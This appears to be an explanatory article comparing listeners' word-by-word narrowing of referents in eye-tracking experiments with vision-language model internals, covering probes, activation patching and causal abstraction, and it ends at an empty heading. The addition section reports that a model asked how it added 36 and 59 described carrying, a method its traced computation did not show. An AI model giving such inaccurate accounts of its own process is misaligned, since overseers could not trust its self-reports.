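# When to expect a model's computation to mirror human cognitive steps

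## Referring expressions and how vision-language models process them

A referring expression is a phrase that someone uses to pick out a particular thing, such as "the five of hearts that is below the eight of clubs." This example comes from *Eye Movements as a Window into Real-Time Spoken Language Comprehension* (1995), in which Eberhard, Spivey-Knowlton and colleagues had people move miniature playing cards on spoken instructions while a helmet-mounted camera tracked their gaze. Listeners narrow down which card the speaker means as the words arrive, and their eye movements show much of this process. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and usually answers in text, can identify the same card from a photograph of the cards and the same phrase.

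A person and a model that choose the same card have not necessarily gone through the same steps. To find the five of hearts below the eight of clubs, a person could find the eight of clubs and look underneath it, or find all the fives of hearts and check what lies above each. A model has even more options. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct answer to a spatial question does not establish that a VLM has located the objects or derived the relation from their positions. The answer can also come from a rough impression of the layout, regularities in what usually appears together, or habits of wording in the training text. Comparing people and models therefore requires evidence about what happens between phrase and answer, which is mostly eye movements for people and measurements of internal activity for models.

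### Target, landmark and candidate set

In this example, seven cards lie on a table. On the left, the ten of clubs is directly above a five of hearts. On the right, the eight of clubs is directly above another five of hearts. The three of diamonds, the king of spades and the six of diamonds lie apart from these pairs and from one another. The king and the six are arbitrary fillers.

The target is the object that the whole expression picks out, here the five on the right. The landmark is the object whose relation to the target lets a listener identify the target, here the eight of clubs. Eberhard and colleagues call the landmark a "context card", and some work on VLMs calls it a "reference object". The candidate set consists of the objects that fit what the speaker has said so far. It starts with seven cards. "Five" cuts it to two. "Of hearts" leaves both, and so does "that is below", because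 each five lies below some card. "Eight" cuts the set to one, so "of clubs" doesn't narrow it further.

That last fact depends on the cards on the table as well as the phrase. If the eight of spades replaced the ten of clubs, two candidates would remain until the final word. If the ten were removed, "below" would be enough. Eberhard and colleagues illustrate this dependence with an example from Olson, in which the same object is "the ball", "the beach ball" or "the large beach ball", depending on what else is in view. "Below" can also be ambiguous. If the two fives are in the same row, the left-hand five is also lower on the table than the eight of clubs, so the researchers told participants that "above" and "below" meant the square immediately above or below a card. A model has no such rule unless the prompt includes it.

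Referring expressions can become complex in several ways. They can combine adjectives, as in "the starred yellow square", where each word describes one property of one object. The expression picks out whatever is starred, yellow and square, regardless of the order in which those properties are checked. ("Large" fits this pattern less well because it depends on the noun, since a large beach ball is large for a beach ball.) A relational phrase such as "the cup left of the book" adds a second object, and "the book" is itself a referring expression with its own candidate set. A relative clause, such as "that is below the eight of clubs", states the relation with a verb. These clauses can nest, as in "the five that is below the eight that is left of the king", which involves three objects and two relations.

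Relations matter most for comparing people with models. A listener processing adjectives might narrow the set of possible targets along the way, but a relation also requires finding a landmark, which is not a possible target. Researchers can look for this step separately. If the landmark is the eight of clubs, they can check whether a person glances at it or whether a model internally represents its location.

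### From a picture and a phrase to one sequence

Most VLMs combine a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and treats them as a sequence. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced this approach in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The sequence runs row by row, so in a grid *W* patches wide, the patch at row *r* and column *c* has index *rW* + *c*, counting from zero. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the connector converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words.

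Many of the studies use Qwen3-VL, a family of open models. Its smallest version divides an image into patches 16 pixels on a side, according to the comparison of models in *ReLoop-UME* (2026). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the connector then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token. A photograph of 768 by 768 pixels therefore yields 48 by 48 patches and 24 by 24, or 576, visual tokens. A card 96 pixels wide and 128 tall covers twelve of these tokens if it lines up with the grid. No single token stands for the eight of clubs, so if the model treats the card as one object, it has to combine information from all twelve.

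Flattening the grid also separates vertical neighbours. The token to the right of a given one comes next in the sequence, but the token directly below it comes 24 places later. Models compensate with position codes. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, adds a learned vector to each patch according to its place in the sequence. Qwen2.5-VL instead rotates the vectors in its encoder by amounts that depend on row and column, so that a comparison between two patches reflects the horizontal and vertical distance between them. Liu and colleagues chose these two model families because they represent the two schemes.

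The model receives the phrase as text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors go into the language model's context like the vector of any other token. The model then processes the image and the phrase as one sequence.

### Layers, attention heads and causal masking

Every token has a state, a vector that the language model's layers update one after another. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL has 36 layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every token separately. Only the attention heads move information between tokens, and *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) relies on this fact.

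An attention head uses token states to compute a query vector for the token that receives information, and a key vector and a value vector for each token that could supply it. The closer the match between query and key, the more weight the head gives to that token's value. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j*'s value is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in each query or key, and the head adds up the weighted values. Suppose the query at the word "clubs" matched the keys on the twelve tokens of the eight of clubs. The head would then bring information about that card, perhaps its location, into the state of "clubs". Whether real heads do this is an empirical question, and the 8-billion-parameter model has 1,152 heads to check, 32 in each of its 36 layers.

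The layers also impose an order. Information added to a token's state in layer 10 can reach other tokens only in layer 11 or later. If a model finds the landmark at one token and uses it at another, it has to find the landmark in a lower layer first. Comparing the order of a model's steps with a listener's therefore often means comparing positions in a stack of layers with times in milliseconds.

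Causal masking also limits each token in the language model to information from itself and earlier tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced this architecture, the transformer, does this by setting the match scores of later positions to minus infinity, so their share is zero. The state at "hearts" therefore contains nothing about "eight", and no later word can revise it. Only the tokens from "eight" onwards can combine the two.

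This makes the order of image and text important. If the image comes first, the language model processes every visual token without influence from the phrase. Later words can draw on the visual tokens but cannot change how the model has encoded them. If the phrase comes first, it can affect that encoding. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) uses the text-first order for this reason.

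Causal masking only partly resembles hearing a phrase word by word. The model has the complete phrase before it produces any output, and it normally processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. Masking limits what information each state can contain, but it does not by itself make the model keep a set of candidate referents or narrow it.

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers. At the end of it, the model converts the state of the last token into a score for every possible next token. It emits one token, appends it to the input and runs again. Because the answer is text, it may not identify which object the model picked out. If two fives of hearts are on the table, for example, "the five of hearts" could refer to either. Experimenters therefore ask for something that only the target has, such as the letter printed inside a shape.

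Some models only partly fit this description. Qwen3-VL also feeds visual features from three depths of its encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The 2-billion-parameter version of the newer Qwen3.5, which *ReLoop-UME* examines, uses ordinary attention in only six of its 24 layers and a variant that needs less compute in the other 18.

### Models that match images with text

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) presented CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder condenses its whole input into a single vector. For each batch of *N* images and their captions, training moves the vectors of the *N* true pairs closer together and those of the other *N*² − *N* pairs further apart. Radford and colleagues used 400 million image–text pairs and batches of 32,768.

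CLIP therefore scores how well a text fits an image but does not generate text. To choose a card with it, someone has to supply the options, for instance as cropped pictures, and take the one with the highest score. The text and image encoders interact only in that final comparison, so the word "eight" cannot draw information from a patch of the photograph at any layer, and CLIP has no place where a phrase could guide a search through the image. Evidence about CLIP is still relevant to the vision encoders of models that generate text, because many of those encoders derive from it. The training of Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder, for example, began with a CLIP-style objective. The evidence is much less relevant to what the language models do afterwards.

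### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. Suppose researchers want to know whether a VLM's state at the word "clubs" encodes which side of the table the eight of clubs is on. They make 1,000 pictures, half with the eight on the left and half with it on the right, run each through the model with the phrase, and save the state of "clubs" at layer 15. They then train a linear probe, which learns weights *W* and an offset *b* to predict the side from *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the saved state. If the probe is right on 95 of 100 new pictures, where guessing would get about 50, the state contains the side in an easily readable form.

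A high probing score can still be misleading, and Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the usual precautions. A powerful probe may memorise its training examples, so Hewitt and Liang proposed also training it on random labels and reporting the difference between the two scores. Others probe a network with random weights for comparison, because a probe can extract a good deal of information even from random features.

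No such control shows that the model uses what the probe finds. Researchers train the probe separately, and its output never enters the model. A probe may read the colour of the tablecloth just as easily from the model's state at "clubs", even if that colour plays no part in the choice of card. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the probing work of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of information present in models, and urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of that information.

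Activation patching tests for an effect. The experimenter copies internal activity from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. Take the question "Which card is below the eight of clubs?" and two pictures:

| | Left side | Right side | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | eight of clubs above queen of spades | ten of clubs above four of diamonds | queen of spades |
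| Picture B | ten of clubs above jack of hearts | eight of clubs above six of clubs | six of clubs |

The experimenter runs the model on A and saves the last token's state at some layer. The experimenter then runs the model on B, replaces B's state at that token and layer with the saved one, and lets the later layers continue from there. If the model still answers "six of clubs", the patch had no effect. If it answers "queen of spades", the saved state already held A's finished answer. If it answers "jack of hearts", which is wrong for both pictures, this suggests that the saved state held a location, the lower left, and that later layers retrieved whichever card picture B has there. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, use this kind of design with coloured squares. Gandikota and colleagues use shapes with letters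 inside, and build their pairs so that each kind of information a patch could move leads to a different letter.

Experimenters often track a model's scores for possible answers as well as the answer it gives. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) measures how much a patch restores the difference in score between the correct answer and the competing one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying also matters. Copying activity from a run with the right answer into a run with an altered input shows which activity is enough to restore the answer. Copying from the altered run into the correct one shows which activity the right answer depends on, although this can miss a component the model normally uses if another part of the model can compensate for it.

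The two methods work well together. Song and colleagues train a probe to detect whether a question is about a given object, then add the corresponding pattern to the object's visual tokens or subtract it to see whether the answer changes accordingly. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard, under which researchers check whether many such interventions change the answer as a proposed series of steps predicts.

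### The models that researchers can open

Both methods require access to a model's internal states, which companies do not normally give to outside users of their strongest systems. The internal evidence therefore comes mostly from open models with about 2 to 32 billion parameters. Song and colleagues study two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Cui and colleagues study five with between 2 and 12 billion. Gandikota and colleagues go up to 32 billion, well short of the largest Qwen3-VL, which has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion for each token. All of these models are far weaker than the strongest public models of late 2026.

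The experiments are also selective because researchers mostly use simple artificial images and keep the cases that the model gets right, to make patching interpretable. Their findings therefore describe how modest models succeed at easy problems. A much stronger model might keep the same steps, merge them or do without them, and experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model cannot show which.

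## What it means for a model to mirror human steps

To claim that a model takes the same steps as a person, we have to describe those steps. A person could find "the five of hearts that is below the eight of clubs" through several different sequences of steps, and on the table of seven cards they all end at the same card.

### Three procedures for the card phrase

Incremental narrowing shrinks the candidate set with each word as it arrives:

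1. Let *C* be the set of all cards on the table.
2. For each word in turn, remove from *C* every card that the phrase so far cannot describe.
3. After the last word, return the card that remains in *C*.

The intermediate results are the successive versions of *C*.

Inside-out resolution starts with the landmark, whose description sits inside the larger phrase:

1. Let *L* be the location of the one card that fits "the eight of clubs".
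2. Let *T* be the card immediately below *L*.
3. If *T* is a five of hearts, return it.

The main intermediate result is *L*. The other five of hearts never comes up, and a listener who works this way cannot start until the phrase is nearly over.

Direct mapping gets from input to answer with no detectable intermediate result:

1. Return *F*(picture, phrase).

*F* is a single function that training has fitted to examples. It might compare every part of the picture with a template of an eight of clubs above a five of hearts. A better measuring method could later reveal a step inside *F* that was not detectable before, so any finding of direct mapping is provisional.

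Mixtures are possible too. A listener could narrow the cards down to the two fives as the words arrive and then use the eight of clubs to choose between them.

### The rabbit in the hat

A different scene distinguishes these procedures. Haddock (1987), in *Incremental Interpretation and Combinatory Categorial Grammar*, studied a puzzle about phrases such as "the rabbit in the hat". Suppose one rabbit sits in a black hat, another sits in a box, and a white hat is empty. People understand the phrase easily, but inside-out resolution fails at its first step because "the hat" on its own fits two objects.

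Haddock's solution builds on a proposal by Mellish to treat word-by-word interpretation as constraint satisfaction. Each unknown object has a set of possible values, and each new word removes the values that no longer fit with the rest. This phrase has two unknowns, a rabbit and the thing it is in:

| Heard so far | Possible rabbits | Possible containers |
|---|---|---|
| "the rabbit" | the one in the black hat, the one in the box | (none yet) |
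| "the rabbit in" | the one in the black hat, the one in the box | black hat, box |
| "the rabbit in the hat" | the one in the black hat | black hat |

The white hat never appears in the last column because it holds no rabbit. When the word "hat" appears, only one hat is still a candidate, so the word identifies both the hat and the rabbit, and neither has to be identified before the other.

Incremental narrowing can therefore handle the puzzle if it keeps a candidate set for the landmark as well as the target. Inside-out resolution has to be changed so that its first step keeps every hat and its second step looks for a rabbit in any of them. Direct mapping handles the puzzle trivially, since *F* can return anything.

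The cards allow the same test. If we replace the king of spades with the eight of spades, which has nothing below it, and shorten the phrase to "the five of hearts below the eight", a procedure that commits to one eight before looking for a five would have to guess, and would fail on about half of such tables. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend this kind of evidence in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, arguing that edge cases and patterns of breakdown can act as "signatures" of particular algorithms.

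### Five grades of mirroring

"The same steps" can mean more or less. Each row below adds a demand to the rows above it.

| Grade | What the model must share with people | Example with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The same output for the same input | It picks the same card |
| Errors | The same mistakes, and the same cases easy or hard | It also does worse when two eights are on the table |
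| Presence | The same intermediate results, somewhere in its activity | A probe can read the location of the eight of clubs |
| Use | An answer that depends on those results | Changing the stored location changes the chosen card |
| Order | The same sequence of results | The eight's location appears before the target's |

A model mirrors a human step in the full sense only if it uses the result of that step to reach its answer, because a result that is present in the model's activity without affecting the answer is not a step towards it.

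The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of describing an information-processing system. The computational level concerns the problem it solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementational level concerns the physical machinery. Sharing answers means agreeing at the computational level, at least on the cases tested. Presence, use and order concern the algorithmic level. Errors are behaviour, but researchers use them as evidence about the algorithm. No grade requires agreement at the implementational level, so the difference between neurons and computer chips does not rule out mirroring.

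In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) apply the first two levels to both people and networks. They argue that symbolic systems such as logic and grammar describe the problems both must solve, but that the processes that solve them may have no tidy symbolic description. On that view, a model and a person could agree about every card without either following any of the three procedures above.

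Matching answers, even when the match is nearly perfect, are weak evidence that two systems compute in the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) studied the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 transformers for each. Every transformer was at least 96 per cent accurate. Sun and Toneva then scored how hard it was to tell the models for two procedures apart by their internal representations, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. Models for the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting models, a large internal difference that accuracy did not reveal. However, this method compares networks with each other, and researchers cannot read out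 a person's internal states in the same way.

Errors narrow the options further, and Griffiths and colleagues want comparisons of people and models to cover errors along with reaction times, uncertainty and what each can put into words. But sharing an error does not establish that people and models reason by the same procedure. Both people and language models, for example, judge the logic of an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable. A model could also follow a human procedure exactly and still make errors that people don't, as when a VLM that cannot make out small print confuses cards that people never confuse. By definition, each grade includes the demands of the earlier ones, but a model can meet a later demand while missing an earlier one.

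A model's mistakes are more informative when researchers can also see the intermediate result. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something: it carries the information, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. Suppose a VLM's internal state encodes the eight of clubs as being on the left when it is on the right, and the model then names the card at the lower left. A model that relied on the stored location would give this wrong answer.

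How finely one divides the procedure also matters. "Find the eight of clubs" was treated above as one step, but it could be divided into finding the eights, finding the clubs and taking the overlap. A model might share the coarse step with people but differ in the finer ones. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports prediction and intervention, and they argue against looking for the one true division. Anyone who claims that a model mirrors human steps therefore has to say which division of the human procedure they mean.

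### Causal abstraction

Testing for use requires a precise way to compare a procedure with a network, and causal abstraction provides one. Researchers write the procedure as a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from earlier ones. For inside-out resolution, the picture and the phrase determine *L*, which together with the picture determines *T*. The researchers then propose a map from each variable to part of the network's activity, such as part of the state at the word "clubs" in layer 15.

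The test is the interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have had for a different input and leaves everything else alone. This means overwriting *L* in the procedure and using activation patching to make the corresponding change in the network. The procedure's output after the change is the prediction for the network's output.

The procedure is an abstraction of the network if two routes always lead to the same result. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome into the procedure's variables, or translate the intervention first and run the procedure. Geiger and colleagues write this condition, with *N* for the network and *H* for the procedure, as

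τ(Run(*N*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i)),

where *i* is an intervention on the network, ω translates interventions and τ translates states. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this agreement alone does not settle where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns every variable its own separate block of the network's activity.

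Pictures A and B from the account of activation patching provide a small example. The eight of clubs is on the left in A and on the right in B. In B, the correct answer is the six of clubs, and the jack of hearts is at the lower left. If *L* takes its value from A and everything else comes from B, inside-out resolution returns the jack of hearts.

Suppose a network's state at "clubs" has only two numbers, (*x*, *y*). Its later layers read off the lower left card if *x* + *y* is negative and the lower right card if it is positive. The state is (1, −3) for picture A, which sums to −2, and (4, 2) for picture B, which sums to 6.

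- Copying only *x* from A into B gives (1, 2). The sum is 3, and the answer stays "six of clubs".
- Copying only *y* gives (4, −3). The sum is 1, and the answer again stays the same.

A researcher who replaced one number at a time would wrongly conclude that the network stores no location here. The map *u* = *x* + *y*, *v* = *x* − *y* fixes this. It turns A's state into (−2, 4) and B's into (6, 2). Replacing B's *u* with A's gives (−2, 2), which converts back to *x* = 0 and *y* = −2. The sum is now negative, and the network answers "jack of hearts", as the procedure predicts. B's *v* stays the same, along with anything it encodes.

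Real states have thousands of entries, so researchers usually learn the map. Distributed alignment search adjusts a rotation of the state until swaps produce the procedure's answers, then tests the rotation on new pairs of inputs. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the procedure's answer.

Suppose a researcher makes 200 swaps. In 100 of them, the eight of clubs is on the same side in both pictures, so the procedure predicts no change, and the network's output matches the prediction in 98. In the other 100, the side differs, and the output matches the prediction in 62. IIA is (98 + 62)/200, or 80 per cent. But if the network answers every picture correctly before any swap, swapping activity that has no effect on its output would still score 50 per cent, because the output would match the prediction in all of the first 100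 cases and none of the others. The 62 out of 100 is therefore more informative than the overall 80 per cent.

The same tool can test the order of the steps. Swapping the location in a lower layer should change what a higher layer encodes about the target if the network computes *T* from *L*, but not if it computes them in parallel.

Geiger and colleagues describe a case in which a learned map was essential. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, which they do if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural procedure is to judge each pair separately and then compare the judgements. In earlier work, Geiger and others could not find those two judgements in any sets of individual neurons in a trained network, but did find them after a rotation.

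### When the map can be anything

The definition does not limit how complicated the map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit, and under fairly weak conditions, any procedure for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. Passing the test therefore doesn't show which procedure the network uses. The two main conditions are that different inputs always produce different states in every layer, and that for each possible answer, some state makes the later layers give that answer. The others are technical, such as the network having enough room for the procedure's variables.

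This is because the map itself can carry out the procedure. Each state corresponds to exactly one input, so a complicated enough map can compute any variable of any procedure from that state. After a swap, it can convert the result back into whichever state makes the later layers give the predicted answer. The same VLM would then pass as an example of both inside-out resolution and its reverse, which starts from the fives.

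Experiments show that this happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The procedure they tested first works out the order in which the names appear and then picks a name accordingly. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached an IIA of 100 per cent on untrained language models with random weights. Rotations came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

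One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The rationale is that later parts of a network can easily use information that is linearly readable, so a simple map is less likely to add computation of its own. But this assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly, and small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do not always do so. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simpler map and a more accurate one, and would decide case by case.

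Geiger and colleagues propose a different remedy. They accept that a network implements a procedure only relative to a permitted class of maps, and ask which of these implementations explain anything. A good explanation should predict what the system does with new inputs. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by comparing two judgements of sameness, the child should also be able to judge pairs of arrows. Similarly, a researcher could learn the map on playing cards and test it on "the cup left of the book". Results from Sutter and colleagues support this remedy. When they tested their non-linear map on names absent from its training data, IIA fell to a low level.

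Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem entirely. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map on a rule that no English speaker follows, under which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". Swaps through this map shifted a small language model's verb preferences as if the model used the rule. The map had joined two unrelated directions in the model's activity, one that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that pushes the output towards singular or plural verbs.

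Their second case is more worrying because the procedure is plausible. In schoolbook addition, 27 + 64 requires carrying a one to the tens, but 18 + 11 does not. If a model stores the carry as a variable, copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81. The researchers reliably made such changes in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation. But when they deleted the two dimensions that the map had found, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. With a similar map, they could also use the carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do.

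The small drop in performance after the deletion is strong evidence that the model does without this "carry", but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) cannot by itself establish that a model uses a human step. The case is much stronger if the map between the model's activity and the step is simple, works on inputs unlike those used to train it, and picks out activity whose removal makes the model's answers worse.

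### How a model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a useful test of the grades because the human procedure is explicit: add the units, write down the last digit, carry the one and add the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, as it answered 36 + 59 without writing out any steps.

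The model used parallel routes. One estimated the sum at about 92 from the numbers' approximate sizes. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model doesn't need to carry, because the estimate supplies the tens digit as long as it is off by less than five.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums in a single step without such guidance. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence for presence, and even weaker evidence for use. If a VLM explains that it found the eight of clubs and looked underneath, it may just be giving the kind of explanation people give.

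A model can mirror one step of a human procedure without mirroring the rest, as it does in this sum. It gives the same answer as a person and uses an intermediate result that many people also know by heart, that 6 + 9 ends in 5. When the researchers replaced the activity for "6 plus 9" with that for "9 plus 9" in another context, the last digit of the output changed from 5 to 8. But the carry did not appear in the traced computation, and the routes ran side by side rather than from units to tens.

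Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so it may have missed a carry step. But other studies also find methods that people don't learn at school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and propose that the models add by rotating the helix. By contrast, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, which is closer to working in columns.

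The transformer architecture does not rule out the schoolbook method of addition. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites work by Kruthoff in which a transformer with only two layers learned to add column by column and carry digits. Whether a model mirrors the human procedure therefore depends on what it learns in training as well as what its architecture allows.

The human side of the comparison needs evidence too, because a person may not use the method they were taught. People learn to add 36 and 59 by carrying, and can do so on paper, but someone adding them in their head may well compute 36 + 60 − 1 instead. No method is taught for understanding a phrase like "the five of hearts that is below the eight of clubs", so researchers have to find the human steps by taking measurements while people listen.

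## How listeners narrow down a referent word by word

Most of these measurements come from visual world experiments, which record where people look in a scene while they listen to speech about it. In the work that Eberhard and colleagues review, one camera on the listener's head tracks an eye and another films the scene from the same viewpoint. The researchers go through the recording in 33-millisecond frames, noting when each word starts and when the gaze moves to each object. People need about 200 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement, so subtracting that time gives an estimate of when a listener decided where to look.

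### Four blocks

The simplest of these experiments uses only adjectives and a noun. Participants see four blocks and hear "Touch the starred yellow square". The blocks can be starred or plain, square or rectangular, and of various colours. The instruction stays the same, but the display determines which word singles out the target:

| Display | Closest rival to the target | Word that settles the target |
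|---|---|---|
| Early | No other block is starred | "starred" |
| Mid | Another starred block, but not a yellow one | "yellow" |
| Late | A starred yellow rectangle | "square" |

Listeners' eyes reached the target soonest in the early display and latest in the late one. If listeners had waited for the whole phrase before interpreting it, their eyes would have reached the target equally late in all three displays. Tanenhaus, Spivey-Knowlton and colleagues report in *Eye Movements and Spoken Language Comprehension* that the eyes started moving within 300 milliseconds of the end of the word that identified the target.

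A simple formula describes this narrowing. Let *D* be the set of objects on display and [*w*] the set of objects that the word *w* describes. The candidate set starts as *C*₀ = *D*, and after the *k*-th descriptive word it is

*C*ₖ = *C*ₖ₋₁ ∩ [*w*ₖ],

the overlap between the previous candidates and the objects that fit the new word. A listener can identify the target as soon as *C*ₖ has one member. In the late display, "starred yellow" leaves two blocks and "square" leaves one.

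The timing supports the idea that listeners keep such a set. In the early and mid displays, they settled on the target about 75 milliseconds after the deciding word ended. In the late display, they needed only about 200 milliseconds from the start of "square". Eberhard and colleagues think this decision was faster because listeners had already narrowed the choice to two blocks.

These displays were so simple, however, that participants might have learned to listen for one telling word and ignore the rest. The researchers used the playing cards to test this.

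### Seven cards

Participants saw seven cards on a vertical board and had to move "the five of hearts that is below the eight of clubs" to the space above another card. In the early display, only one five of hearts had a card directly above it, so participants could identify the right one at "below". The mid display was the example table, where they could identify it at "eight". In the late display, the eight of spades replaced the ten of clubs, so they could not identify it until "clubs".

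The results came in the same order as with the blocks, but listeners were slower. They settled on the target about 500 milliseconds after the deciding word in the early and mid displays, and about 100 milliseconds before that word's end in the late display. Eberhard and colleagues attribute the longer times to the larger displays and to cards being harder to tell apart than blocks.

Listeners also looked at several cards along the way. To describe these looks, the formula has to keep pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a possible target and *y* a possible landmark, and remove each pair that no longer fits the words. The table compares the remaining candidates in the mid display with the gaze of one listener:

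| Heard so far | Possible targets | Possible landmarks | Where she looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the five of hearts" | left five, right five | (none yet) | left five, right five, left five again |
| "… that is below" | left five, right five | ten of clubs, eight of clubs | ten of clubs |
| "… the eight" | right five | eight of clubs | eight of clubs, then right five |

The averages across listeners show the same pattern. In the early display, listeners looked mostly at the two fives while hearing "five of hearts that is". In the mid and late displays, they looked at each of the two possible landmarks more than at any other card, including the fives, while hearing the relation ("above the") and the start of the landmark's name ("eight of"). After the deciding word, the probability of looking at the target peaked at 0.48 in the early display, 0.61 in the mid display and 0.59 in the late display.

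These looks distinguish between the three procedures for the card phrase:

- **At "five of hearts"**, inside-out resolution has nothing to look for, because the speaker has not mentioned the landmark. Listeners nevertheless look at both fives, as incremental narrowing predicts.
- **At "below the"**, listeners look at the ten and the eight of clubs. Neither is a five, so a procedure that keeps candidates only for the target gives no reason to look at them. Haddock's version, which also keeps candidates for the landmark, does.
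- **At "eight"**, the listener in the table looks at the eight of clubs and then at the five below it. Inside-out resolution predicts this too, but here the listener has already reduced the choice to two pairs.

Direct mapping fits poorly because it does not explain why participants looked at the ten of clubs, which is never a possible answer. If listeners applied the function *F* afresh after every word, that would explain the looks at the two fives, but not the looks at the ten. The looks at the ten also count against the idea that participants were only listening for a telling word.

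The pattern therefore best fits incremental narrowing over pairs. In terms of the grades of mirroring, it is evidence about which intermediate results people have and in what order they reach them. It is weaker evidence that people use those results, because a look might accompany a decision without contributing to it.

Listeners start narrowing down the referent before a word ends. When Eberhard and colleagues asked people to pick up a candle, listeners settled on it, on average, 55 milliseconds before the end of its name. When there was also candy on the table, they settled 30 milliseconds after the end, because the start of "candle" fits both objects. They sometimes looked at the candy first.

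### Words that imply a comparison

The set formula treats each word as a test that an object passes or fails, but listeners also take account of why a speaker would choose a word. Suppose a display contains a large red square, a small red square, a large blue circle and a small yellow triangle, and the speaker says "Touch the large red square". Two objects remain after "large", but a speaker who meant the circle would have little reason to mention its size, because there is only one circle.

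Tanenhaus and colleagues describe an experiment with displays of this kind. Listeners looked at the target sooner when the speaker stressed the adjective, as in "the LARGE red square", than when the speaker used neutral stress. To test whether stress helped simply by drawing attention to size or by making the word longer, the researchers also used displays with a large and a small red square and a large and a small blue circle. Stress no longer helped in these displays, where both large objects had a smaller partner, so listeners had evidently used the contrast between the objects.

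Similar effects occur without special stress. Sedivy, Chambers and colleagues, in *Systematic Uses of Context in the On-Line Interpretation of Adjectives*, asked people questions such as "Is there a tall glass?" The display contained a glass and a pitcher that was taller than the glass but not tall for a pitcher. When the glass was of ordinary height, people answered "yes" only 58 per cent of the time, but adding a short glass to the display raised this to 95 per cent.

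Listeners also looked at the short glass on 47 per cent of trials, compared with 7 per cent for an unrelated object in the same place. Mistaken looks at the pitcher began on average 198 milliseconds after the start of "glass", and looks at the short glass after 472 milliseconds. Because eye movements take time to prepare, listeners probably chose the pitcher based on "tall" alone, then looked at the short glass for comparison once they had heard the noun.

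In a second experiment, listeners heard an instruction to pick up the tall glass and move it. They looked at the tall glass sooner when a short glass was also present. *Perceptual, Semantic, and Pragmatic Factors Affect the Derivation of Contrastive Inferences* reports contrast effects for adjectives like "tall" in three languages.

The comparison may also depend on what the speaker can see. If a screen hides the smaller of a pair of objects from the speaker, that object gives the speaker no reason to call the other one "big". According to *Spontaneous perspective-taking in real-time language comprehension*, Heller and others found clear evidence that listeners take this into account immediately.

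### A probabilistic version of the formula

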